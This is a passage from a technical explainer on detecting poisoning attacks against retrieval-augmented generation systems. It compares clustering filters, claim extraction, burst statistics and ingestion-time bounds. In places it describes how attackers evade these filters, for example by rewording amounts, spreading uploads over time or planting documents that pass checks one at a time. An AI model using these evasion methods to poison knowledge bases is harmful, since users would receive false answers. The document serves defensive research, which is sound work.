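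An attacker can also write amounts in ways the program doesn't recognise. Amounts in words, shortened forms such as "$15.5K" and phrases such as "103.3% of the prior year" evaded it every time. In all, 43 of 139 disguised claims got through. Patil argues that such wording also makes it harder for the model to repeat the false amount. This may be true of the small model in Patil's test, which had 1.1 billion parameters, but current models have no trouble with amounts such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars".

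An attacker can also exploit the rule that sources must agree by planting many documents. Suppose two genuine sources give $15,000 and the register also counts new documents that it has flagged. The first false document is suspicious, and the next eight or so are disputed. The tenth counts as verified because nine of the 11 other sources agree with it. The register should therefore count only sources that someone has reviewed, or limit each contributor to one vote. An operator could also use the register's records to count new documents that give the same unfamiliar amount, which would help to detect a burst, but Patil does not test this use.

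### Claims without numbers

Most claims in a company's documents are not amounts, so a list of number patterns would miss conflicts such as the one between "Customers must return laptops by post" and "Any branch accepts returned laptops". A language model can extract such claims by listing each passage's subject and assertions. In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract a document's purpose, its entities and the relations between them, and then to compare the result with a small set of verified documents.

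Their filter removes a document only if both this comparison and a separate test for tight clusters of embeddings flag it. Requiring both protects honest documents but lowers recall. If each test catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of honest documents, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 81% of attacks and flag 0.25% of honest documents. For 10,000 honest uploads, that reduces false alarms from 500 to 25.

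Extracting claims this way requires at least one model call for every new document, whereas Patil's patterns take about seven milliseconds. It also exposes another model to the attacker's text, which could include instructions to misreport what the document claims. An operator can make fewer model calls by running the faster comparisons first. MinHash finds the copies, embeddings find groups on the same subject, and the language model processes only those groups to determine which documents agree. But any group the embedding step misses never reaches the language model.

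### Filters that group the retrieved passages

Most published defences make these comparisons later, among the passages retrieved for a question. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the expert-scoring design of the same name, sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously tight one. Before removing a cluster, it checks whether the passages also share wording, to avoid deleting a genuine passage grouped with a planted one. In a second stage, the model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training.

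The first stage works on groups and fails on single documents. On Natural Questions with a small Llama model, the attack success rates were:

| Share of retrieved passages that are planted | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

At 20% there is only one planted passage, so there is no group to find. The defence then relies almost entirely on the second stage, which depends on the model being able to answer correctly without the retrieved passages. It may be able to do that for the author of a famous novel, but not for a particular shop's returns policy.

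*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a system that first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the retrieved set into two clusters and picks out five prominent words. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, it treats the larger cluster as planted. Otherwise, it treats the smaller one as planted. It then removes the estimated number of passages, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

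This defence cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 89% to 2% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro when there were four planted passages for every genuine one. It needs no extra calls to a language model and took less than a second per question. But the result depends on the rest of the system. With six planted passages for every genuine one, the average attack success rate across three sets of questions fell to 13% in one RAG design but only to 62% in another.

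GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-copies and groups the rest. It scores each group of at least three passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its tightness, and removes the group with the highest score. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on an average of 4% of questions in HotpotQA, 1% in Natural Questions and 8% in MS-MARCO. Jiao and colleagues found that the planted passages were closer to one another than to the genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases.

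Other filters treat agreement between passages as a reason for trust. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe one in *RAGSentinel*, which passes each retrieved passage through a separate open model, measures how it shifts the model's internal state, and removes the passages whose shifts are furthest from the centre. They prove that only genuine passages remain if fewer than half are planted and the planted ones are clearly separated from the rest. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes another filter, ReliabilityRAG, which looks for contradictions between passages and keeps a largest possible set that has none.

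GuardRAG would therefore discard the kind of group that RAGSentinel would keep. Either choice can be right, because the two methods are designed for different attacks. A method that relies on the majority works while the attacker's passages are in the minority. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded against ReliabilityRAG on 16% of questions when the attacker could plant three of the ten candidate passages, and on 46% when the attacker could plant five. A method that discards tight groups still works with five planted passages, but it will sometimes delete honest documents that agree.

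### When the close group is the truth

Honest documents often make the same claim in different words, much like Lee and Kim's planted groups. For example, within days of a company announcing a new returns policy, the support team updates its answers, a notice goes up on the intranet and three branches write their own summaries.

Jiao and colleagues tested this situation by adding extra versions of correct passages to a collection with no planted documents. Accuracy stayed at 90% when they added near-identical copies, because GuardRAG removes these before it looks for groups. When they added paraphrases instead, the filter wrongly flagged them as an attack and removed 36% of the genuine passages, and accuracy fell to 72%.

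RAGDefender's formula for questions that one passage can answer has the same weakness, but more severely, because its estimate of the number of planted passages is never zero. Suppose a search retrieves five genuine passages. Four give the 30-day limit in similar words, and one explains how to pack a laptop. If those four share the prominent words, the formula gives an estimate of 5 − 1 = 4 planted passages. RAGDefender then removes the four that answer the question and keeps the packing instructions.

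Similarity alone can't separate these cases from an attack. A reviewer would also check who wrote the documents, whether they come from one original and whether an approved policy supports them, which a filter can't do with only the retrieved text. A check at ingestion can use the contributor's account, the signed record and the time of arrival. It can also hold a suspicious group in staging until someone has reviewed it, whereas a filter at question time has to keep or delete each passage within seconds.

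## Detecting a sudden rise in similar documents

Several employees could have written four pages with the same returns limit over several years, or one attacker could have written them in an afternoon. A burst detector distinguishes these cases by comparing the number of similar pages that arrive in a given period with the usual rate.

### Setting up the count

The program assigns each new or edited document to a group, using its embedding or the claims extracted from it. It counts each document once per group, no matter how many passages the document contains, and adds up the documents from all accounts. The count also has to cover the whole collection. Large databases split their index across several machines. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) found that checking each machine separately reveals no burst if the attacker gets only one document onto each.

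The program estimates the usual rate from past arrivals. For example, 112 documents over eight weeks average two a day, which is enough data to put the daily rate at roughly 1.8 to 2.2. If staff publish mostly on Mondays, the program should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays. The operator should also leave out days that are still under investigation, because an undetected attack raises the estimate and makes the next attack harder to notice. A new subject has no history, so the program has to use the average rate of other subjects when they were new.

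The last choice is the window, the period over which the program counts documents. Calendar days are convenient, but an attacker can add half the documents before midnight and half after. A rolling 24-hour window avoids this, though high counts are then more likely to occur by chance.

### Testing one day's count

Suppose a subject usually gets two documents a day and today gets nine. The simplest model of arrivals is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that documents arrive independently at a steady average rate. If λ is that rate, the chance of exactly i documents is e^(−λ) × λ^i / i!, and the chance of nine or more is

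P(9 or more) = 1 − (P(0) + P(1) + … + P(8))

With λ = 2, the probability of nine or more documents in a day is about 0.00024, or one day in 4,200. For one subject, a count that high is strong evidence that something has changed. But in a collection with 5,000 such subjects, a limit of nine produces an average of about 1.2 false alarms a day.

A limit of nine is also too high to catch many attacks. Someone who plants five documents in a day, as in the PoisonedRAG experiment, reaches it only if at least four legitimate documents arrive that day too, which happens on 14% of days. Narrower groups allow a lower limit. Suppose the program tracks 100,000 specific claims, each appearing in about one document a month. The chance that three or more documents contain a given claim on the same day is about 0.000006, so a limit of three gives about 0.6 false alarms a day across all the claims, and the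 five planted documents exceed it. This works only if the program puts all five in the same group despite their different wording.

Real arrivals are not independent, which makes false alarms much more common. For example, people may upload a policy with its summary and its form, so that the same average of two documents a day arrives in sets of three. Three sets on the same day are then enough to reach nine documents. The chance of that is about 3%, which gives roughly 150 false alarms a day across the 5,000 subjects.

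An operator can check for clustering by comparing the variance of the daily counts with their mean, which are equal under the Poisson model. If the variance is larger, the negative binomial distribution is a better choice because it has a separate parameter for clustering. With a mean of two and a variance of four, a limit of nine gives about 54 false alarms a day, and the operator would have to raise the limit to 15 to reduce that to 1.3.

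### Attacks spread over a month

An attacker can also add documents slowly. If the same subject gets 60 documents in an ordinary month and the attacker adds ten more, one every three days, the total is about 70. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here 7.7, so the ten planted documents raise the count by only 1.3 standard deviations. Legitimate arrivals alone reach 70 in about 11% of months, so a limit of 70 would cause around 560 false alarms a month across 5,000 subjects. To cut that to about one, the operator needs a limit near 90, and in an ordinary month the attacker could add 29 documents without reaching it.

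More generally, m planted documents stand out by

m / √(λ × w)

standard deviations, where w is the length of a window in days that contains the whole attack. Ten documents stand out by 7.1 if they all arrive in a day, by 2.7 if they take a week and by 1.3 if they take a month. A short window catches only part of a slow attack, while a long one buries a quick attack in legitimate documents. An operator can run daily, weekly and monthly counts side by side, but each one adds false alarms of its own.

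### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking factory output, avoids choosing a fixed window. It keeps a running total of the amount by which each day's count exceeds an allowance:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + count − allowance)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a set level. Suppose a subject normally gets two documents a day, the allowance is 3 and the alarm level is 9. Daily counts of 4, 5, 3, 6, 4 and 5 give S values of 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 9, so the alarm goes off on the sixth day, although no single day had more than six documents.

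Under the Poisson model, these settings produce almost the same number of false alarms as a daily limit of nine, which makes the two methods easy to compare. If the rate doubles to four a day and stays there, the cumulative sum raises an alarm after about nine days on average, compared with 47 for the daily limit. If nine documents arrive on one day and the rate then returns to normal, the daily limit catches them at once, but the cumulative sum usually misses them because it rises by only 6 that day.

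### Kleinberg's burst model

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, analyzed the gaps between arrivals instead of daily counts. Real gaps are uneven, so simple rules based on them tend to report many short, spurious bursts and split long bursts into pieces. Kleinberg's model prevents this by adding a penalty for declaring a burst.

The model has a normal state, in which documents arrive at the rate λ, and a burst state, in which they arrive s times as fast. It can have further states with still higher rates, which lets it represent a short, intense burst within a longer, milder one. A program then finds the sequence of states that best balances fit to the gaps between arrivals against a penalty for moving to higher states. The penalty is γ × ln n for each state moved up and zero for moving down, where n is the number of gaps in the record and the operator chooses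 γ.

For m documents that arrive over t days, treating the period as a burst improves the fit by

m × ln s − λ × (s − 1) × t

The program declares a burst if this is greater than the cost. With 90 days of history at two documents a day, n is 180, and with γ = 1 the cost is 5.2. The table compares all three methods on the same arrivals:

| Arrivals | Daily limit of 9 | Cumulative sum | Kleinberg, s = 2 | Kleinberg, s = 3 |
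|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in one day | Alarm | Usually none | None (4.2) | Burst (5.9) |
| 4 a day for 14 days | 26% chance of an alarm | Usually an alarm | Burst (10.8) | Burst (5.5) |
| 70 over 30 days | Almost never | Rarely | None (−11.5) | None (−43.1) |

A low s favours long, mild bursts, and a high s favours short, sharp ones. For live monitoring, Kleinberg's method with s = 2 works much like a cumulative sum with an allowance of 2.9 documents a day and an alarm level of 7.5. Its main advantage is that it also estimates when a burst began and ended, which helps an operator who has found one poisoned document identify others that arrived with it. A fixed daily limit is enough for attacks that take a few hours, and a cumulative sum is the simplest way to catch a small rise that lasts.

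The model assumes that no two documents arrive at the same moment, so it doesn't work for bulk uploads. Kleinberg designed another version for batches, which uses the share of documents on a subject instead of the gaps between arrivals. Suppose that on an ordinary day, 2 of 400 uploads concern returns. If the company moves an old archive into the collection and 9 of that day's 1,800 uploads concern returns, the share is still 0.5% and the program finds no burst.

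Kleinberg tested the batch version on the titles of research papers about databases and found bursts in the words "data" and "base" in the late 1970s. The bursts arose largely because many authors still wrote "database" as two words. A detector that groups documents by their words can therefore flag a change of spelling or house style as new interest in a subject.

### Telling an attack from a popular subject

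Counting documents can reveal a burst but not its cause. Researchers studying fake product reviews faced this problem long before RAG, because a successful television advertisement can produce a burst of reviews just as a paid review campaign can. In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined 210,761 Amazon reviews of software. They divided each product's history into two-week periods, smoothed the counts and looked for peaks above the product's average. They found 10,251 bursts, involving 4,465 people who had written more than one review.

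To separate the two, they assumed that fake reviewers tend to appear in bursts with other fake reviewers. They linked everyone who had reviewed in the same burst and scored each person on several signs:

- how few of the person's reviews Amazon had marked as verified purchases
- how far the person's ratings differed from other people's
- how many of the person's reviews fell in bursts
- how similar the reviews were to one another
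- whether the person's reviews in bursts all came within a short period

The method labelled 508 people as spammers, 794 as genuine and the rest as mixed. Three employees of a shopping site then judged a sample of 50 people from each of the first two groups. On average, they considered 38 of the 50 labelled spammers to be fake, and one of the 50 labelled genuine. When the method used only the links and the verified purchases, they considered 28 of the 50 labelled spammers to be fake. The extra signs helped a good deal, but about a quarter of the people flagged still looked honest to the judges. Fei and colleagues could not measure recall, and their signs don't work for someone who has written only one review, so the method would have little to score if an attacker opened a new account for every planted document.

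In *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to reviewers who repeatedly post about the same businesses at about the same time. Facebook was already using a similar idea against fake "likes" in its CopyCatch system, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) describe in *CopyCatch*. The system looks for at least n accounts that have all liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within one short period. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with n = 20, m = 5 and a period of one week. With those settings, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four pages without being caught, but no more than 19 a week on any further page. Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the system had caught and found that all had used deceit.

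SynchroTrap, a later Facebook system, needs a less exact pattern. Two actions match if they have the same target or come from the same internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The program measures the share of two accounts' actions that match over a week and groups the most similar accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in August 2013. Facebook's other defences had caught only about 253,000 of these accounts. Specialists confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts sampled from each of the five services it monitored were malicious.

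That precision depends partly on group size. Facebook discarded groups below 200 accounts because almost every account in the larger groups was malicious. Five documents on one subject can be enough to poison a collection, and they would fall far below this cut-off and below both of CopyCatch's example limits. An operator who lowers the limits to five accounts and one subject will flag any five colleagues who write about a new product in the same week.

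Cao and colleagues also prove that SynchroTrap limits an attacker who spreads actions out over time, even one with unlimited accounts, but the limit is too high to matter. With one-hour periods and a week of data, their formula allows up to about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts per target.

The Facebook results also show that account age is an unreliable sign. Among the malicious accounts that installed rogue apps, 29% were fake, while 64% belonged to people whom attackers had tricked or infected with malware. Although a burst from new accounts deserves suspicion, one from old accounts may also be malicious.

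An operator can combine several signs by multiplying the odds of an attack by a factor for each one. Suppose one burst in 100 is an attack, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that most of the accounts are new in 60% of attacks and 5% of legitimate bursts. A burst from mostly new accounts then has its odds multiplied by 12, which raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 11%. If the documents also share a network address, as they do in 40% of attacks and 5% of legitimate bursts, the odds rise by another factor of eight and the probability reaches 49%. These rates are invented, and an operator would have to estimate them from past bursts. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent. A group of new employees in one office would show both, so the true probability is probably lower.

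### When every document is different

Attackers can now reword each text and vary its timing at almost no cost. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect on detectors by adding invented campaigns to real messages from up to 195 channels on the messaging service Telegram. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, which mixed ten ordinary posts a day with posts that promoted a fictional claim. A language model wrote all the campaign posts.

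The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random campaign channel above a random genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it suits | AUC | Changed campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Matching times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
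| Similar meaning within six hours | Four posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One vague post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The method's results on slow campaigns are worse than they look, because the genuine channels far outnumbered the ten in the campaign. A person who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found, on average, at most one from the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 17% of the genuine ones. These were mostly channels that relay the same sources. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels.

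A poisoning attack would probably be harder to detect than these campaigns, which each left evidence over two weeks. Even the slowest campaign produced 140 posts, whereas the PoisonedRAG experiment used five documents per question.

Detection may also be harder when honest writers use AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which one language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. By the detector's measure, these channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones, and the detector's AUC fell to about 0.6. Using a single model for every channel exaggerates the effect, but a company's documents could also become more similar if employees all draft them with the same assistant.

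There is less direct evidence that real campaigns have changed. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared posts on Twitter, now X, during presidential debates in 2016 and 2024. Within groups of posts on the same theme, the average word overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.27. But the 2016 posts came from a known Russian operation and included many retweets, which are copies by design, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection about the election. One of the 2024 groups contained 1,372 differently worded posts about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, as one would expect from ordinary people reacting to news.

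Timing may still be useful as separate evidence. *The Moltbook Illusion*, a 2026 study of a social network for AI agents, found almost no association between the regularity of an account's posts and signs in their content, so one can reveal what the other misses. But an attacker can vary timing too. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research showing that coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that AI agents with varied rhythms can evade detectors that look for matching times.

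### Legitimate bursts

Most bursts in a busy collection have innocent causes, and the right response depends on the cause:

| Cause | What the operator can do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch or policy change | Record the date and the approved source in advance | An attacker adds false documents on the same day |
| Syndicated report | Count copies from one verified origin as one document | The original report is wrong |
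| Bulk upload | Compare the subject's share of the batch with its usual share | Poison hidden among thousands of files |
| Breaking news | Wait for reviewed sources and label the answer as provisional | Correct information arrives late |

Bursts from planned events are the easiest to handle. In Kleinberg's own e-mail, messages about a research grant programme came in bursts before its application deadlines, so they were predictable from a calendar. An expected burst should raise the limit for that subject, but the check should stay on so that the program can still compare each document with the approved announcement and hold any that contradict it.

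On news sites, similar documents published close together are weak evidence of an attack because newspapers syndicate stories. When a press agency publishes a report, 40 newspapers may carry it within the hour. Copies also spread quickly on Telegram, where half of all forwarded messages went out within about two hours of the original and a tenth within about two minutes. Counting copies as one document removes these false alarms, but an attacker's copies then count as one too. The search program should therefore return only one copy, so that duplicates can't fill the top k results.

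Breaking news can push document counts above any limit based on ordinary days. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, about ten times the daily median for that summer. Ten planted messages would have been about 0.1% of that total. Because an attacker can hide in such a surge, the program should count documents by claim as well as by subject. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran campaigns during the war, comparing meanings still identified the campaign channels, but comparing words caught 80% of them only by also flagging 56% of the genuine channels that collect open-source intelligence.

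Search engines usually respond to a burst of interest in a subject by favouring new pages. In 2007 Amit Singhal, then a senior engineer at Google, described to The New York Times a part of its ranking system called "query deserves freshness". It treated a subject as current if news sites and blogs were writing about it or if many people were searching for it, and then ranked recent pages higher. This is useful after an earthquake, but if a document system copied the method and looked only at new documents, an attacker's burst would push the planted documents up the ranking. Counting searches as well makes this harder, because the attacker would also have to fake public interest.

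In 2021 Google began to warn some users that results for their search were changing quickly and that reliable sources might take time to appear. While a burst is under review, an AI assistant can likewise mention that new information is coming in, answer from documents that someone has already checked, and leave the new ones in staging.

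## What alarms on incoming documents miss

A burst alarm works only if an attack differs from honest uploads in something the alarm measures as documents arrive. In August 2026 Pathak and Sharma argued in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that an attacker can remove that difference. In their experiments, a small group of planted documents took over the search results for a chosen question, and a program that compared embeddings at ingestion couldn't distinguish the group from an honest upload on a niche subject. The paper responds to a filter that Pathak and Sharma had published two months earlier.

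### The filter for documents that match too many questions

In a large set of embeddings, a few, called hubs, lie close to an unusually large number of others. If an attacker creates a hub document, the search retrieves it for many unrelated questions, so one upload can affect many answers. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tested a filter that stops hubs before they enter the index.

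The operator first collects a set of test questions. For each one, the program finds the tenth-closest document in the collection and stores its similarity to the question, which is the score a new document has to beat to enter the top ten. When document d arrives, the program computes

h(d) = (test questions whose top ten d would enter) / (all test questions)

and holds the document for review if h(d) reaches a limit. The experiment used 100,000 documents on finance and medicine and 5,571 test questions. Pathak and Sharma chose the limit so that the filter flagged 1% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary documents. It came to 0.0007, so a document failed if it matched about four of the test questions. The check added about 3% to the time needed to process a document.

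| Documents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Planted hubs, made directly as embeddings | 100% |
| Planted hubs, made as text | 91% |
| Overviews and definitions | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 0% |
| The 1% of documents that questions retrieve most often | 86% |

The filter works well on the attack it targets, although recall on one type of hub fell to 58% with one of the five embedding models. Its main drawback is that it also flags the majority of the most popular documents. These make up 1% of all documents, so they probably account for most of the 1.2% of random documents that the filter flagged. A popular page and a planted hub both match many questions, so someone has to check where each came from to tell them apart.

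The June paper excludes attacks on a single question and attacks that use several documents. It mentions, but does not test, a monitor for many low-scoring documents on one subject.

### Ten documents that pass one at a time

*Coverage Is Not Containment* examines both excluded cases. The attacker plants a group of documents that all match one target question, but each matches too few of the test questions to fail the filter. Pathak and Sharma assumed an attacker who knows the embedding model, the filter and its test questions, which is more than most real attackers would know.

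Ten planted documents took all ten places in the search results in almost every attack, and the filter nearly always admitted all ten. Fewer documents took proportionally fewer places. Even a single closely matching document passed the filter for about half of the 10,200 questions in the collection. It passed more often for questions on outlying subjects (61%) than on central ones (38%), because few test questions lie near an outlying subject.

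Pathak and Sharma then passed the search results to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The planted claim appeared in 88% of its answers, and never appeared when they planted nothing. A check for unnatural wording flagged none of the documents. But the claim was a made-up code, and all ten passages contained it. The result therefore shows that a small model repeats a claim when the passages offer no alternative, but not how often a current model would choose a false returns policy over a true one in the same results.

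### What the burst tests caught

Since each document passes on its own, the next step is to examine documents that arrive together. The first group test measured how similar each document was to the closest matches in its batch. Pathak and Sharma used a demanding comparison to set the threshold, choosing bulk uploads of real documents on a single subject and allowing the test to flag 1% of them. The test detected the simple version of the attack every time.

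The attacker then adapted by using documents that were less similar to one another. These passed the first group test but still matched the target question closely enough to fill the results. A second group test counted how often documents in a batch would enter the top ten for the same test questions. With both tests and the original filter running, the attacker still held an average of 4.5 of the top ten places.

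The 4.5 places remained under stricter limits, at every false-positive rate up to 10%. They disappeared only when the second test flagged every legitimate upload on a single subject.

The figure of 4.5 is specific to one set-up. It rose to 7.8 on a collection of general web text. When Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the system with five embedding models, it ranged from 7.6 to 9.3, and the model that had given 4.5 in the main experiment gave 8.8. Using a fifth as many test questions also roughly doubled it. The evidence that something gets through is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

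They did not measure how often 4.5 places are enough to change an answer. Older models need fewer. When Munir and colleagues limited planted passages to a tenth of what GPT-3.5 received, the model still gave the attacker's answer to most questions.

An average near five places could arise in different ways, and an operator would want to know which one occurred. If the tests flagged about half of the documents in every attack, an alarm would go off each time, and a reviewer who looked at the whole batch could find the rest. If the tests caught every document in about half of the attacks and none in the others, those other attacks would raise no alarm.

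### The bound on recall

Pathak and Sharma argue that better tests of the same kind would not help. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B that of honest batches of the same size. For any program that decides from the embeddings in a batch and the test questions,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

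Suppose a program can see only how similar the documents in a batch are:

| Similarity within the batch | Honest batches | Attack batches |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% |
| High | 10% | 20% |

The distance is half the sum of the differences, or ½ × (10% + 0% + 10%) = 10%. A program that flags every high-similarity batch has a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The gap between these rates is 10 percentage points, the largest the bound allows. To reduce the false-positive rate to 1%, the program can flag only one in ten of those batches, which lowers its recall to 2%.

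The bound follows from the definition of the distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of batches, between the probability that an attack batch falls in the set and the probability that an honest batch does. Every detector flags some set of batches, so its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the distance. This remains true if the detector flags some borderline batches at random. The attacker can also choose the version of the attack closest to honest uploads.

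The inequality shows that poisoning is hard to detect only if the distance between the distributions of attacks and honest uploads is close to zero in practice. The inequality holds for any two distributions, and if attacks and honest uploads never looked alike, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow a perfect detector.

### How close attacks are to honest uploads

To estimate the distance, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches. It used every measurement they could derive from the embeddings, including the similarities within a batch, how its documents spread out and where they sat relative to the test questions. Its AUC (where 0.5 is chance) depended entirely on which honest batches they compared the attacks with.

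| Honest batches | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random groups from the collection | 1.00 |
| The most similar groups in the collection | 1.00 |
| Groups on niche subjects that few test questions cover | 1.00 |
| Groups of real documents placed at positions like the attack's | 0.46 |

To pass the original filter, the planted documents have to sit in a region with few test questions nearby, and the classifier identified them by that position. Pathak and Sharma consider this unfair to honest specialists, whose documents on a subject the collection doesn't cover might fall in the same kind of region. They therefore placed groups of real documents in such regions, and the classifier could no longer distinguish them from planted ones.

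The objection has some force. A company that launches its first printer has no earlier questions about printers, so a program that checks position may well mistake its new manuals for an attack. But the experimenters chose where to place the batches that matched the attack, rather than using records of where people's uploads fall. Every group they left in its natural place, including those on niche subjects, was perfectly distinguishable from the attack. The experiment does not measure how often honest uploads fall in the regions they chose, which is the crucial number.

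The share of attacks a classifier can catch at a given false-positive rate depends heavily on how many honest batches fall in the same regions as attacks. In the published results, the classifier had a 1% false-positive rate on a mixture of honest batches, caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the honest batches specially placed in such regions. If it flagged almost none of the others, the specially placed batches made up about a quarter of the mixture (1% divided by 3.8%). If they had made up only 0.5%, a program could have flagged every batch in such a region and caught nearly all the attacks with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. A shop that writes about the same products every year may be close to that case, while a research archive that constantly takes in new subjects may be closer to the experiment.

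A classifier's failure also doesn't prove that the distance is near zero. Its recall minus its false-positive rate is only a lower limit on the distance, so a different classifier might detect a difference that this one missed. The chance-level result is good evidence about the measurements Pathak and Sharma used, but it does not prove that detection must fail.

The bound also doesn't account for a text's claims, arrival time or contributor, all of which an operator can check at ingestion. For example, a program that extracts return limits uses information the classifier never received, because embeddings barely reflect such numbers. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the bound doesn't apply to signed records of origin either, since these also provide information the classifier doesn't receive. They also write that an attacker could escape burst checks by adding the documents gradually from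 several accounts, but they did not test this.

More information makes attacks easier to distinguish from honest uploads, but an attacker can offset this by copying honest timing, wording and account histories. It is harder for the attacker to leave out the false claim, because the documents have to support it in some way to change the answer. Pathak and Sharma conclude that defence at admission is "a dead end for coordinated poisoning". Their evidence supports this for filters that use only embeddings, provided that honest uploads often fall in uncovered regions. It doesn't apply to a staging area where somebody reads the documents.

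### Detection from users' questions

An alternative is to check which questions retrieve the new documents after they are added. For each question, the program measures what share of the top ten results arrived recently. It also counts how many different questions retrieve the same group of new documents. A group planted to target one question will rarely appear in results for others, whereas a legitimate upload about returns should appear for questions about laptops, phones, receipts and refunds.

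In the test, Pathak and Sharma planted 300 attacks alongside 300 honest new uploads. The detector caught all 300 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its true recall under those conditions is probably at least 99%, compared with 4.2% for the classifier at ingestion.

This is a large improvement, but the conditions favoured the detector. The honest uploads covered subjects that people asked about, and 714 ordinary questions retrieved them, or about 2.4 per upload. Many company documents get fewer questions. If new groups of pages on rarely used equipment received an average of 2.4 different questions in their first week, arriving independently, 22% of the groups would receive exactly one by chance and look like an attack.

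Waiting for more questions would reduce these false alarms, but people who ask in the meantime may get the false answer. The proposed detector checks past searches periodically, so it can't stop the answers those searches have already produced. If a subject comes up once a year, the false answer reaches the only person who asks before the detector can flag it.

A false claim about a popular subject could appear to be in wide demand, because people ask for the same fact in many ways. For example, "How long do I have to return a laptop?" and "Can I still send my laptop back?" might both retrieve the planted documents.

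Pathak and Sharma list, but did not test, four ways an attacker could adapt: aim at popular questions and accept fewer places in the search results, spread the documents over several such questions, add them so slowly that they no longer count as recent, or send fake questions. Fake questions are easiest to send to a public assistant that requires no account. In a company, the program can count how many employees asked instead of how many questions they sent, so an attacker would need several accounts to imitate demand.

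Thornton tested a simpler measure of the same kind, which compares how often a document comes up for sensitive questions and for ordinary ones:

score = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + ordinary retrievals)

A document that comes up for 19 sensitive questions and one ordinary question scores 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, flagging documents by this score caught 16.7% of the planted documents in a collection of computer-security questions and 66.7% in one from Wikipedia. There would be about seven and ten false alarms a day, respectively, which one person could review. The detection rates equal one sixth and four sixths, so the test may have used as few as six planted documents, and the difference between the collections could be partly chance. The operator also has to decide in advance which questions are sensitive, and a legitimate page about resetting passwords would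 score almost as high as a planted one. Thornton describes a version that flags a sudden rise in retrievals of a previously unused document, but did not test it.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a proposal, older than either experiment, to suppress documents that come up almost exclusively for a narrow set of questions. That would be risky as a general rule, because most legitimate documents also come up for few questions. In the June experiment, about 99% of ordinary documents would have entered the top ten for fewer than about four of the 5,571 test questions. Coming up for few questions is suspicious only together with other signs, such as several new documents displacing established ones.

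### Attacks that need one document

A burst test looks for groups of similar documents, so it misses a single planted document. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to one document per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across the three usual question sets and four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Under the same limit, the standard form of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83%.

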